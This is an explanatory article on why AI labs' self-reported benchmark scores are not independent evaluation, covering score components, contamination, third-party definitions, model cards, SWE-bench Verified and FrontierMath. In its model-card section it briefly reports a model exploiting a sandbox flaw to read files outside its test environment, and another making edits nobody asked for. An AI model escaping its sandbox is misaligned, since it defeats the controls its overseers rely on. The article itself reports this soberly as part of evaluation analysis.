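# Third-party AI benchmarks, and why a lab's own scores are not independent evaluation

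## What a benchmark score consists of, and what first, second and third party mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. When a lab (the company that built a model) releases that model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores, often in a longer document called a model card or system card, which also covers the model's uses and safety findings. Universities, non-profit groups and specialist firms wrote many of these benchmarks. But the lab ran them on its own model, chose the settings and decided which scores to publish, so the scores are the lab's own claims about its product, even when someone else wrote all the questions.

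Much of the confusion here arises because people use "third party" to describe a test, the organization that ran it and the resulting score. A third party may have created the test without having produced the score.

### The parts of a score

One reported result is that GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) trace this score in *Evaluation Cards*. It is the model's accuracy, the share of answers that are right, on the problems labelled "advanced-math" in MATH-500, a smaller selection from MATH. The score comes through Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests many companies' models. The short claim "0.994 on MATH" doesn't show that the score covers only part of the set, or who did the measuring.

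The first component of a benchmark score is the set of tasks, and the number of tasks limits how finely the benchmark can separate two models. If a model gets 90 percent right on 500 questions, the margin of error from chance is about 2.6 points either way at the usual 95 percent confidence level. On 50 questions it is about 8 points, so a two-point gap between two models scoring around 90 percent is almost no evidence that either is better.

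A benchmark score also depends on a scoring rule. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the model's letter with the correct one. For open-ended answers, the grader is often another language model that follows a written marking scheme, and it makes mistakes too. *Best Practice* (2026), NAAIMES's guide for outside evaluators, recommends checking a sample of the grader's marks against human marks. NAAIMES is a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

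A model's name does not fully specify what was tested. "GPT-4" covers several dated versions, and companies that serve the same model to customers may compress it to save money, or may limit how much text it can take in at once. Most current models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. More effort generally increases both the score and the cost.

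The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks. It sets the prompts, the tools the model may use, the retries, and the limits on time or on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, a project to store evaluation results in one common format, count the different scores that different testing software produces among the main obstacles to comparing results. Evaluators can also tune a harness to a test. If someone tries fifty prompts and reports the best score, that score reflects some luck as well as skill, unless it comes from a final run on questions that weren't used to choose the prompt. NAAIMES describes failing to keep the tuning questions separate from the final ones as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent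 of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the reported score.

The number of attempts can change a score more than any of this. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task on each independent try. With one try per task, its expected score is 30 percent. With five tries, if one success is enough, its expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Researchers call this rule pass@5. In general, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each try. If at least three of the five tries must succeed, the same model's expected score is 16 percent. All three scores are correct, and which one matters depends on how the model is used. Pass@5 is relevant to a programmer who can check each attempt automatically, but not to a patient reading one answer about a drug dose.

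The last part of a benchmark score is the decision to publish it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, points out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. The first point is easy to confirm, since almost all the public results that Reuel and colleagues collected lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

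### Contamination and held-out questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Labs train models on large amounts of internet text, which can accidentally include benchmarks posted on public websites. The model's score then reflects memorisation as well as ability. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and can solve half of the rest, it scores 60 percent, but it would score 50 percent on new questions of the same difficulty. Training a model on a benchmark's format, without its contents, can also raise its score.

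The usual defence is to hold questions out. A test's author keeps some or all of the questions private, or publishes the questions but withholds the answers. Strictly, held-out questions are hidden from the lab as well as the public. This is hard to achieve because many of the strongest models run only on computers that the lab or its partners operate, so an evaluator has to send each question there to get an answer. Secrecy then depends on what the operator promises about retaining data and whether it keeps that promise.

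Even when the questions are private, a model with web access may look up related answers during the test, or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. These are faults in the harness, not the training data. Evaluators deal with them by cutting off the internet where the task allows and by reading the transcripts.

### First, second and third party

In product testing, the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines these terms. A test is first-party if the organisation that provides the product carries it out. It is second-party if the tester has a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, a possible customer, or a consumer group or regulator acting for users. It is third-party if the tester is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

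The labels describe activities rather than organisations, so the same firm can do third-party work on one product and first-party work on another. A consultant who tests a product on the provider's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, but a contract alone does not determine the label. An investor who tests the product is also doing first-party work, though many people would think of the investor as an outsider.

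AI researchers mostly classify auditors by their contractual relationship to the company instead. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of people who audit AI systems, defines first-party audits as those done by a company's internal teams, second-party audits as those done by contractors, and third-party audits as those done by people with no contractual relationship to the company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same range as in-house, contracted and independent. The two schemes agree on first and third parties but differ on second parties.

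| Who runs the test | ISO/IEC 17000 | Common AI-research usage |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own staff | First party | First party |
| A firm that the lab hires and directs | First party | Second party |
| A firm that the lab hires but does not control | Third party, if it has no user's interest | Second party |
| A bank deciding whether to buy the model | Second party | Third party |
| A regulator acting for consumers | Second party | Third party |
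| A university with no tie to the lab and no plan to use the model | Third party | Third party |

Costanza-Chock and her co-authors list the US National Institute of Standards and Technology among the regulators that carry out third-party audits. Under the ISO definitions, however, a public body that tests products to protect consumers is a second party, because it represents the users.

AI researchers also disagree about these terms. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) stays close to ISO's definitions. Its second party is the other side of a contract, such as a government agency checking software it is buying, or someone that side hires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an outsider hired by the company an "external" auditor, while Birhane and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call the same contractor "internal". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, counts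 work by outsiders who add capacity to a developer's internal testing as third-party assessment. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, define a third party as people outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes a colleague from another department.

A dispute over pymetrics, a company whose software screens job candidates, shows why these terms matter. Researchers working as contractors for pymetrics examined its code, tested the system on deliberately biased data, and presented their full method and results at an academic conference. The company then marketed the work as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Many members of the conference's community objected to that label in an open letter, because pymetrics had paid for the study and several of its employees were among the authors. Their objection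 would have been weaker if the company had used the term "contracted evaluator", which means only that it hired an outside body.

### A third-party test can give a first-party result

Suppose a university writes 1,000 chemistry questions and puts them online with an answer key. A lab downloads them, runs its new model on them and reports a score of 87 percent in the model card. The benchmark is third-party because the university wrote the questions, set the scoring rule and controls the benchmark. The result is first-party because the lab ran the test and chose the model version, the harness, the number of attempts and whether to publish the score.

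An outside group can also do the reverse and run a lab's own published test on that lab's model. The result is then third-party, even though the lab made the benchmark. This may be the more useful of the two arrangements for catching an inflated score, because both the lab and the outside group would have to explain a wide gap between their results. It is less useful for revealing that the lab chose easy or unrepresentative questions.

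Databases of evaluation results record part of this. Batzner and colleagues maintain one with a field for the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer, with values that include first-party, third-party and collaborative. Reuel and colleagues use it to show readers where a score came from, but note that its main weakness is that evaluators report the relationship themselves. A hired outsider doesn't clearly fit any of those three labels and could reasonably pick "third-party" or "collaborative". The field also doesn't record who wrote the test. In an unsigned comment in EvalEval's *Review summary*, a collection of feedback on the format, someone proposes recording the makers of the dataset, the evaluation and the model separately, and asks what to do when one company is all of them. Recording separate names would answer that question, but the form would take more work to fill in.

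### Six questions about independence

An evaluation is independent here if the lab doesn't control it and whoever runs it has no stake in the result. No single label captures both conditions, so it helps to ask the same six questions about every score.

1. Who wrote the test? The author decides what counts as the skill and what counts as a right answer. A lab that writes its own test may well choose tasks it has been working on, without any bad faith, and its model has probably improved most on those.

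2. Who can see its questions? Anyone who can see them can train on them. Even without training, a lab that holds the questions can adjust prompts and settings until the score rises.

3. Who ran it and chose the settings? The arithmetic of attempts shows how much room this leaves. Taking part in a test is also different from controlling it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, describe a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the researchers found no record of Kenya running a model.

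4. Who selected the results? If a lab measures ten things and prints the best six, every number can be accurate and the picture still flattering. The same goes for an outside evaluator's findings when the lab decides which of them to quote.

5. Who pays or owns the evaluator? A firm that hopes for the next contract has a reason to be gentle, whatever the present contract allows. Free computing credit can have a similar effect: Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as a resource that the evaluator controls, and credit from a provider as only partly so. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, and want standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly one. A commentary, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. That would loosen the tie between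 one lab and one evaluator, though the industry as a whole would still be paying.

6. Who can block or cut publication? Labs have a fair claim to keep some things private, such as security details, and a contract may give them a redaction right, the power to remove non-public information from a report. Without clear limits the same power can remove embarrassment. HireVue, another candidate-screening company, commissioned an outside audit, put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement and drew criticism for misrepresenting what the auditors had found.

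### Independence, access and competence

An independent evaluator must be outside the lab, because a lab cannot be free of its own control. The lab's testing team may be honest and may know the model better than anyone, but the company is also competing on capability, speed and market position. Brundage and colleagues see this as a structural conflict of interest that puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a release early. Readers of the published table cannot tell whether that happened.

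Being outside the lab does not guarantee independence, because an outsider can depend on the lab for money, access to the model or permission to publish. An outsider can also have a stake in the result, as a rival lab does when it would benefit from the model doing badly. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, so an evaluator can have either one without the other.

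Birhane and colleagues observe, however, that auditors with no formal connection to a company typically struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation, and Brundage and colleagues say much the same about AI labs. Outsiders with the fewest ties often see only what any customer sees. An evaluator who wants to look deeper usually has to sign an agreement. Brundage and colleagues say that the terms of these agreements are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

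An independent evaluation can still use a bad test. A set of puzzles may be titled a test of "reasoning" but measure only puzzle-solving. Outsiders also make mistakes that the lab's own engineers would be less likely to make. They may use a prompt that suits a different model, test a copy of the model that a hosting company has compressed, or set up the software wrongly when running the model themselves. Most of these errors lower the score, so readers may take a low independent score as evidence that the lab exaggerated when the cause was a testing error.

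ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. This helps others check a result after publication. To catch a faulty copy of the model before publication, NAAIMES advises outside evaluators to check on a small set of questions that their results roughly match the developer's own scores or other published ones, and to investigate any large gap. This check is sensible, but it makes the lab's score a reference point for the outside evaluator's. If evaluators look for bugs only when their score is below the lab's, their score will tend to drift towards it, and agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it appears.

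## A lab's model card, and how its scores are chosen, run and reported

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each released model to come with a one- or two-page record of what it was for, what data its makers had tested it on and how well it had done. They worried most about averages, because a system that analyses faces can have a low error rate overall and a much higher one for dark-skinned women. They therefore asked developers to report results by group, and one of their two worked examples breaks down a smile detector's error rates by age and gender. They also asked developers to explain why they chose their test data.

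Labs have kept the name "model card" but changed much else about the document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Its main table of capability scores compares the model with two older Claude models and one competitor. Google's cards are shorter and closer to the original idea. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the purpose of a card as giving essential information, including known limitations and safety performance, and warns that the lab may update the card.

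### Where the scores and the outside findings appear

Anthropic releases its top model in two forms. Claude Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block some requests about biology and computer security. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, for organisations Anthropic has vetted. The card for version 5.1 begins with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. It then covers computer security, harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts on its own, its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and its welfare. The capability scores come last, starting on page 167.

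*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card for the next version section by section, and the safety sections come in the same order. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a different order, with performance straight after the introduction and safety and alignment near the end. Someone who reads only the post sees the scores early but doesn't see the methods, which are in the card.

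Google spreads the same material over several documents. Google DeepMind's August model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), has a short paragraph on the kinds of skill tested, a table comparing the model's scores with those of rival models, and a link to a separate page on methods. For Gemini 4 Argon, a larger model, Google published a card and a much longer safety report in October. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the card to 13 October.

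Outside evaluators appear mostly in the safety material. Anthropic states that it ran most of its evaluations in-house. In the 5.1 card, outsiders' work appears under AI research ability, the robustness of the safeguards, and attempts to hijack the model with hidden instructions. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, appears in the part on AI research. In the 5.2 card, METR's findings are again in that part, and the findings of the UK government's AI Security Institute are in the alignment section. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section called "Independent External Safety Testing" and another with the same title in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

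In each case the lab is describing someone else's work. Anthropic's executive summary covers METR's findings in one sentence, describing them as consistent with Anthropic's own low estimate of risk. That may be a fair summary, but a reader has to check METR's own account to find out. But Anthropic also used the card to disclose an incident it could have left out. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic itself rated the incident as low in severity.

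The capability scores also include a few outside results. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran its own test, CursorBench, and Anthropic says Cursor measured and reported all the scores independently. Another company, Proximal, ran its test of very long engineering tasks in its own harness. A model card can therefore include third-party results, so the reader has to check who ran the test in each row. Cursor's independence is limited, though, because its product runs on models from several labs, including Anthropic's. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a customer testing what it buys is a second party.

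### What the footnotes disclose

Anthropic's main table has 14 rows. According to the note beneath it, the company ran its new model at maximum reasoning effort with default sampling settings (which control how random the answers are) and averaged each score over five trials unless otherwise stated. The competitor's figures come from that developer's own documents or from public leaderboards.

Google's notes are similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports single-attempt scores for Google's model by default, but averages several trials on small benchmarks to reduce the effect of luck. For other companies' models, it uses the scores those companies reported, at their highest reasoning settings where available. An earlier card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, also rules out majority voting unless the table indicates it.

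A comparison table built this way puts several labs' first-party results side by side. Each lab has presumably done its best for its own model, which is fairer than having one lab run every model, but the settings differ. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer, Anthropic gives 55.8 percent for Fable 5.1 and 37.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its model in Claude Code, its own coding tool. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the public leaderboard, where the model ran in OpenAI's tool, Codex. The 18.5-point gap is therefore between two combinations of model and tool, which makes it more useful to a programmer choosing between the two products than to someone who wants to know which model is better.

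GPT-5.6 Sol has no score in six of the table's 14 rows. It has the best score in one of the other eight, ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Older Claude models have the best score in another four rows, so the model Anthropic was launching is far from leading in every row. But the table shows only the benchmarks Anthropic included, out of the hundreds a lab can choose from.

More reasoning effort can lower a model's score. On FrontierCode, a coding test from the company Cognition, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, with 63.6 percent on the extended version. At higher settings it made more small changes that nobody had asked for, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file, and the grader counts any change outside the task as a failure. Anthropic reported the medium score, compared it with the older Fable 5's score at that model's own best setting, 64.9 percent, and disclosed all of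 this. But if a lab runs a model at five effort levels and reports the highest score, that score will benefit a little from luck, as the best score from fifty prompts does.

Anthropic also found that an instruction to be brief reduced the unwanted edits, but it reported the scores without that instruction because adding it would have changed the official test. On another coding test, DeepSWE, staff read the transcripts of failed attempts and concluded that some of the model's solutions were as good as the expected solution, or more rigorous, but they did not change that score either. Their complaint about the grading is plausible, since automatic tests for code often accept too narrow a range of solutions. However, a lab has a strong reason to look for grading errors that hurt its model and much less reason to look for errors that help it, which it will miss if it reads only the failed attempts.

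Even careful disclosures sometimes contain errors. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June and corrected it two days later. It changed the effort level at which the model did best on one benchmark from "max" to "high", changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures, and credited an outside group for its contribution to a biology test. The Mythos and Fable labels matter because the two have different safeguards, which affect scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about five points more than Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model.

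### One row: SWE-bench Verified

From late 2024 until early 2026, when the leading labs launched a model, they nearly always reported its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Most of what can happen to a third-party benchmark once labs start competing on it has happened to this one.

Researchers at Princeton University and their collaborators released the original SWE-bench in 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a project's code and a user's description of a problem, and has to change the code to solve it. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The tests that failed before the human programmers' fix should now pass, and the rest of the software should still work. Because the projects are public, the human fixes are public too.

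Some of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's authors to filter them out. In a review of 1,699 tasks, 93 software developers flagged 38 percent for vague descriptions and 61 percent for tests that might reject a correct fix. OpenAI published 500 tasks that had passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, its leading model at the time, scored 33 percent on the new set and 16 percent on the original. OpenAI had now chosen the tasks used to score its own models and its competitors', though it had good reasons for removing tasks and anyone could inspect the result.

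The harness mattered even more than the choice of tasks. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the original tasks, with an early harness and 28.3 percent with a better one. Each lab then built its own harness for SWE-bench Verified, so each lab's score in a launch table also depended on how well it had built its harness.

A model can have several scores on the same benchmark, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when Anthropic launched it in February 2025. Eleven of the 500 tasks would not run on Anthropic's computers. The model scored 62.3 percent if those tasks count as failures and 63.7 percent if they are left out. Anthropic also reported 70.3 percent for a method that used more computing power. The model tried each task several times, Anthropic threw out attempts that broke the project's existing tests, and a scoring model chose among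 the rest. Two months later OpenAI left out 23 tasks when it tested GPT-4.1 and reported 54.6 percent, adding that the score would fall to 52.1 percent if the missing tasks counted as failures. Both companies disclosed these choices, but a reader who compared 70.3 with 54.6 would have been comparing scores that differed in the number of tasks, the harness and the number of attempts.

The six questions about independence are easy to answer for a row like this. Academics wrote the test, and OpenAI selected questions from it. Anyone can see the test's questions and answers. The answer to the other four independence questions is the lab, which ran the test and chose the settings, selected the results, paid the staff who did the work, and could have left the score out.

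In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and advised other labs to do the same. The first of its two reasons was that many of the remaining hard tasks were broken. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least 59.4 percent of them had tests that would reject a working solution, for instance by requiring a function name that the task description never mentioned or checking for features it never asked for.

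That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84 percent, however good it was, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used a model to test what its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash knew about the tasks. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or specific details of the problem description, which means it had seen them in training. The two faults make each other worse, and beyond a certain point a higher score is a sign of better memory. For example, if a test requires a function name that appears only in the original fix, a model that understands the problem may still fail unless it remembers the fix.

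OpenAI was hardly a neutral judge, since a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5, had the top score. But readers don't have to take OpenAI's word about the broken tests, because the tasks are public and other programmers can check whether the tests are fair. Other labs seem to have come to agree with OpenAI. Anthropic's September 2026 model card omits SWE-bench Verified and lists three related tests instead, including SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement.

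### One attempt, a vote, or any of five

Besides single-attempt scoring (pass@1) and any-of-k scoring (pass@k), labs sometimes use majority voting, which takes several answers to a question and submits the most frequent one.

Suppose a model faces questions with two possible answers and is right 60 percent of the time on each, independently on every attempt. Its expected single-attempt score is 60 percent. With a majority vote of five, it needs at least three correct answers:

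- exactly three correct: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four correct: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five correct: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

The sum is 0.683, so voting raises the score to about 68 percent. If one correct answer in five is enough, the model fails only when all five are wrong, and the score is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent. Guessing by coin flip would score 97 percent under the same rule, so the rule measures almost nothing on a two-answer question.

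Voting helps only where the model is right more often than it is wrong. If it has a 40 percent chance of answering a question correctly, a vote of five lowers that to 32 percent. If the model always gets the same 60 percent of the questions right and the other 40 percent wrong, all three rules give 60 percent, because repeating a question never changes the answer. Real benchmarks are somewhere in between. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, Anthropic found that for about two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80 percent of the time or at most 20 percent. Extra attempts would make the most difference on the remaining third.

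The best-known dispute over these rules concerns Google's Gemini Ultra. Google announced the model in December 2023 as the first to beat human experts on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The launch page listed scores of 90.0 percent for Gemini Ultra and 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4, but the two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 was given five example questions with answers and then replied once. Gemini Ultra reasoned through each question 32 times, and a rule picked the final answer. Google's technical report included both models' scores under both methods.

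| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned answers, with a rule for choosing | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 was ahead by 2.7 points under the first method, and Gemini Ultra was ahead by the same margin under the second. Neither method is wrong, but the launch page compared Gemini Ultra's higher score with GPT-4's lower one.

The rule for choosing among the 32 answers also affected the score. If enough of them agreed, the system submitted the majority answer. Otherwise, it used the model's single most likely answer. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using questions kept apart from the final test, as is good practice. With plain voting, Gemini Ultra would have scored 85.0 percent, while GPT-4 would have scored 87.3 percent under either rule. Google put human experts at 89.8 percent, so its claim that Gemini Ultra beat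 them depended on a procedure few users of the model would follow.

Google's later notes are a clear improvement because they use single attempts by default, but some tables still mix scoring methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from August 2025, combines single-attempt scores with best-of-32 results from MathArena, an outside project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions. A lab can also test many versions of a model and publish the best result, as the dispute over Meta's Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena ranking showed.

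### What a large database shows about self-reported scores

In their June 2026 study *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked what information accompanied each result.

Outside checks were rare. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of the 49,865 pairs of one model and one benchmark in the results. Most of these single-source scores seem to come from outsiders, not labs. A typical one is a leaderboard's score for a model that nobody else has tested in the same way. Labs are the only source for 0.8 percent of pairs on safety benchmarks, 12.5 percent on general benchmarks and 15.1 percent on agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a task over many steps and the harness matters most.

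The researchers then looked at 180 pairs for which both the lab and an outsider had reported a score. They checked for the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls randomness, and the maximum answer length. On average, the outsiders' records had 16.6 percent of these fields filled in, compared with 0.0 percent for the labs' records.

Where several parties had reported on the same pair, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 7.2 percent of cases. The researchers also found 181 groups in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these (51.9 percent), the scores differed by more than the threshold.

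The figures of 7.2 and 51.9 percent differ so much because they have different denominators. About 900 pairs have more than one reporter, but in many of them probably no two organisations report the same metric, so there is no difference to record. The smaller set of 181 groups is a better guide to how often organisations disagree when they measure the same thing, which is about half the time. It is also a small and unusual set, since people tend to retest famous models on popular benchmarks, perhaps especially when they doubt a score.

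None of this shows that labs inflate their results. The researchers counted how often scores differed by more than the threshold, and we can't tell from those counts whose score was higher. Both organisations in a group may be outsiders rather than labs. They may also have used different harnesses or effort settings, which alone can move a score by far more than 5 percent, as the examples above show.

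Chance is another explanation, because the same threshold applies to every benchmark regardless of size. Suppose a model has an 80 percent probability of solving each of 100 tasks, and two honest evaluators each run it once with identical settings. Their scores will differ by more than five points about one time in three.

The 0.0 percent for labs also overstates how little they disclose. Many outside results come from standard testing software, which records settings automatically, while labs tend to describe theirs in prose, often loosely. Anthropic's note that it used "default sampling settings", for example, gives some information but no number for the temperature field. Still, the finding shows that outsiders can rarely repeat a lab's test exactly from what the lab has published. This is a real failing, and it makes any inflation of scores hard to detect.

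A test for inflation would compare pairs of lab and outside scores with matching settings to see whether the lab's score was usually higher. Anthropic's card has four such pairs, for two older models on the two Terminal-Bench tests. Both Anthropic and the public leaderboards used Claude Code as the harness.

| Test and model | Anthropic's score | Public leaderboard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
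| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% | +0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% | −2.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% | −1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% | +3.3 |

Anthropic's score is higher in two of the four pairs and lower in the other two, and the average difference is close to zero. Four pairs are very few, Anthropic chose to print them, and they cover the older models, although the temptation to exaggerate is greatest for the new one. Still, they are the right kind of evidence and show no sign of inflated scores. Large gaps do occur elsewhere, as with OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI paid for.

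### What labs leave out

Accurate scores can still be selectively reported. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) searched for evaluations of seven subjects that labs tend to skip: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Their 2026 version, published at a machine-learning conference, covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 sources that appeared after release.

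The abstract describes all 248 later sources as third-party, but the detailed count is 211 wholly third-party, 17 wholly first-party, and 20 in which a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models. In those 20, the researchers labelled the developer's results for its own model first-party and its results for the others third-party. This fits the usual definitions, though a rival lab is not an independent evaluator.

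The researchers found that developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and that it was declining for bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously. Part of the difference in rigour may come from the method, because the researchers kept only peer-reviewed work among the outside papers they found by search, but included developers' blog posts and press releases without that filter. The method does less to explain the sparseness, because a developer with good results on bias could have reported them in any of those documents.

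The researchers also interviewed developers, who said in effect that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule. If that is right, the gaps in model cards have little to do with concealment. Customers ask how well a model codes but seldom how much water its data centre uses, and the cards reflect that. Mitchell originally proposed that cards include error rates for different groups, which is the kind of material that has become less common.

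### The case for self-reporting

Only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the training run cost or what the content moderators earned, as Reuel and colleagues point out. More outside testing would not help much here. Reuel and colleagues want rules that would require developers to disclose such information.

Labs also have the model first. Customers deciding on launch day whether to switch need some evidence, and the lab has had weeks or months to produce it. Outsiders can sometimes publish scores by then too. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) appeared on 30 September, when Google was still rolling the model out to selected users and had not yet opened it to the public. The firm scored it at 53 on its own index of intelligence, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and listed the effort setting for each model. It also reported details that a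 lab might play down in a launch post. Gemini 4 Argon used more than twice as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra, and its lower cost per task, $1.99 against $3.26, depended on a temporary half-price offer. But the lab controls access to a model before its public release, so it has a say in who can publish on the first day.

Another argument is that labs know how to get the best out of their own models. This matters more for safety than for marketing. If the question is whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a clumsy test is dangerous because it can make the model look harmless, and the people who trained the model are less likely to run one. Outsiders who rely on the public version also may not get answers from the model they are trying to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when several independent organisations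 tried to test Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic's system passed others to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a coding test, the rate of such fallbacks was 100 percent, so a score reported for Fable 5 would not have measured that model.

Anthropic could avoid the problem by testing Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, but the company created both the obstacle and the exemption from it. Labs' skill is a good reason for them to run tests and share their harnesses and advice, but a weaker reason to exclude other evaluators, since a lab could give them the same access that its own staff have.

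Labs also have an advantage in cost. Proximal's benchmark has 34 tasks, each run five times, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a task. A single score therefore takes 170 runs and up to about 3,400 hours of model time. Proximal managed this, but a university department might well be unable to. A lab pays only what it costs to run its own computers.

Labs sometimes publish results that favour a rival. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, graders rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the expert's 47.6 percent of the time. The highest-scoring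 OpenAI model, GPT-5, reached 38.8 percent.

OpenAI designed and ran this test and could have withheld the result, so its publication is evidence against the view that labs publish only what flatters them. But this is one example, and publishing did OpenAI little harm. OpenAI gained from the broader finding that AI was approaching the standard of human professionals, and it could also report that GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, while Claude's strength was in presentation.

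OpenAI had written and released those 220 tasks, so an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, could build its own version of the test, GDPval-AA. The firm runs it on models from OpenAI and other labs and scores them with ratings like those of chess players. In Anthropic's September card, Fable 5.1 has a rating of 1853 on the second edition of GDPval-AA and GPT-5.6 Sol has 1711. On the usual chess scale, a 142-point lead means winning about 69 percent of direct comparisons.

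## FrontierMath, a test written outside the lab and paid for by it

OpenAI wrote GDPval, and an outside firm later ran its own version. By contrast, Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, built the mathematics test FrontierMath with outside mathematicians. But OpenAI paid for the test, owned the questions and produced the score that made it famous.

### How Epoch built the test

Epoch wanted problems that no model had seen in training and that a computer could grade. In September 2024, according to Scientific American, it hired Elliot Glazer, who had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics, to work on the project. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check, so nobody has to read a proof. A mathematician who wrote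 problems for the hardest level recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the answer had to be an exact number of about 20 digits or more, which rules out lucky guesses.

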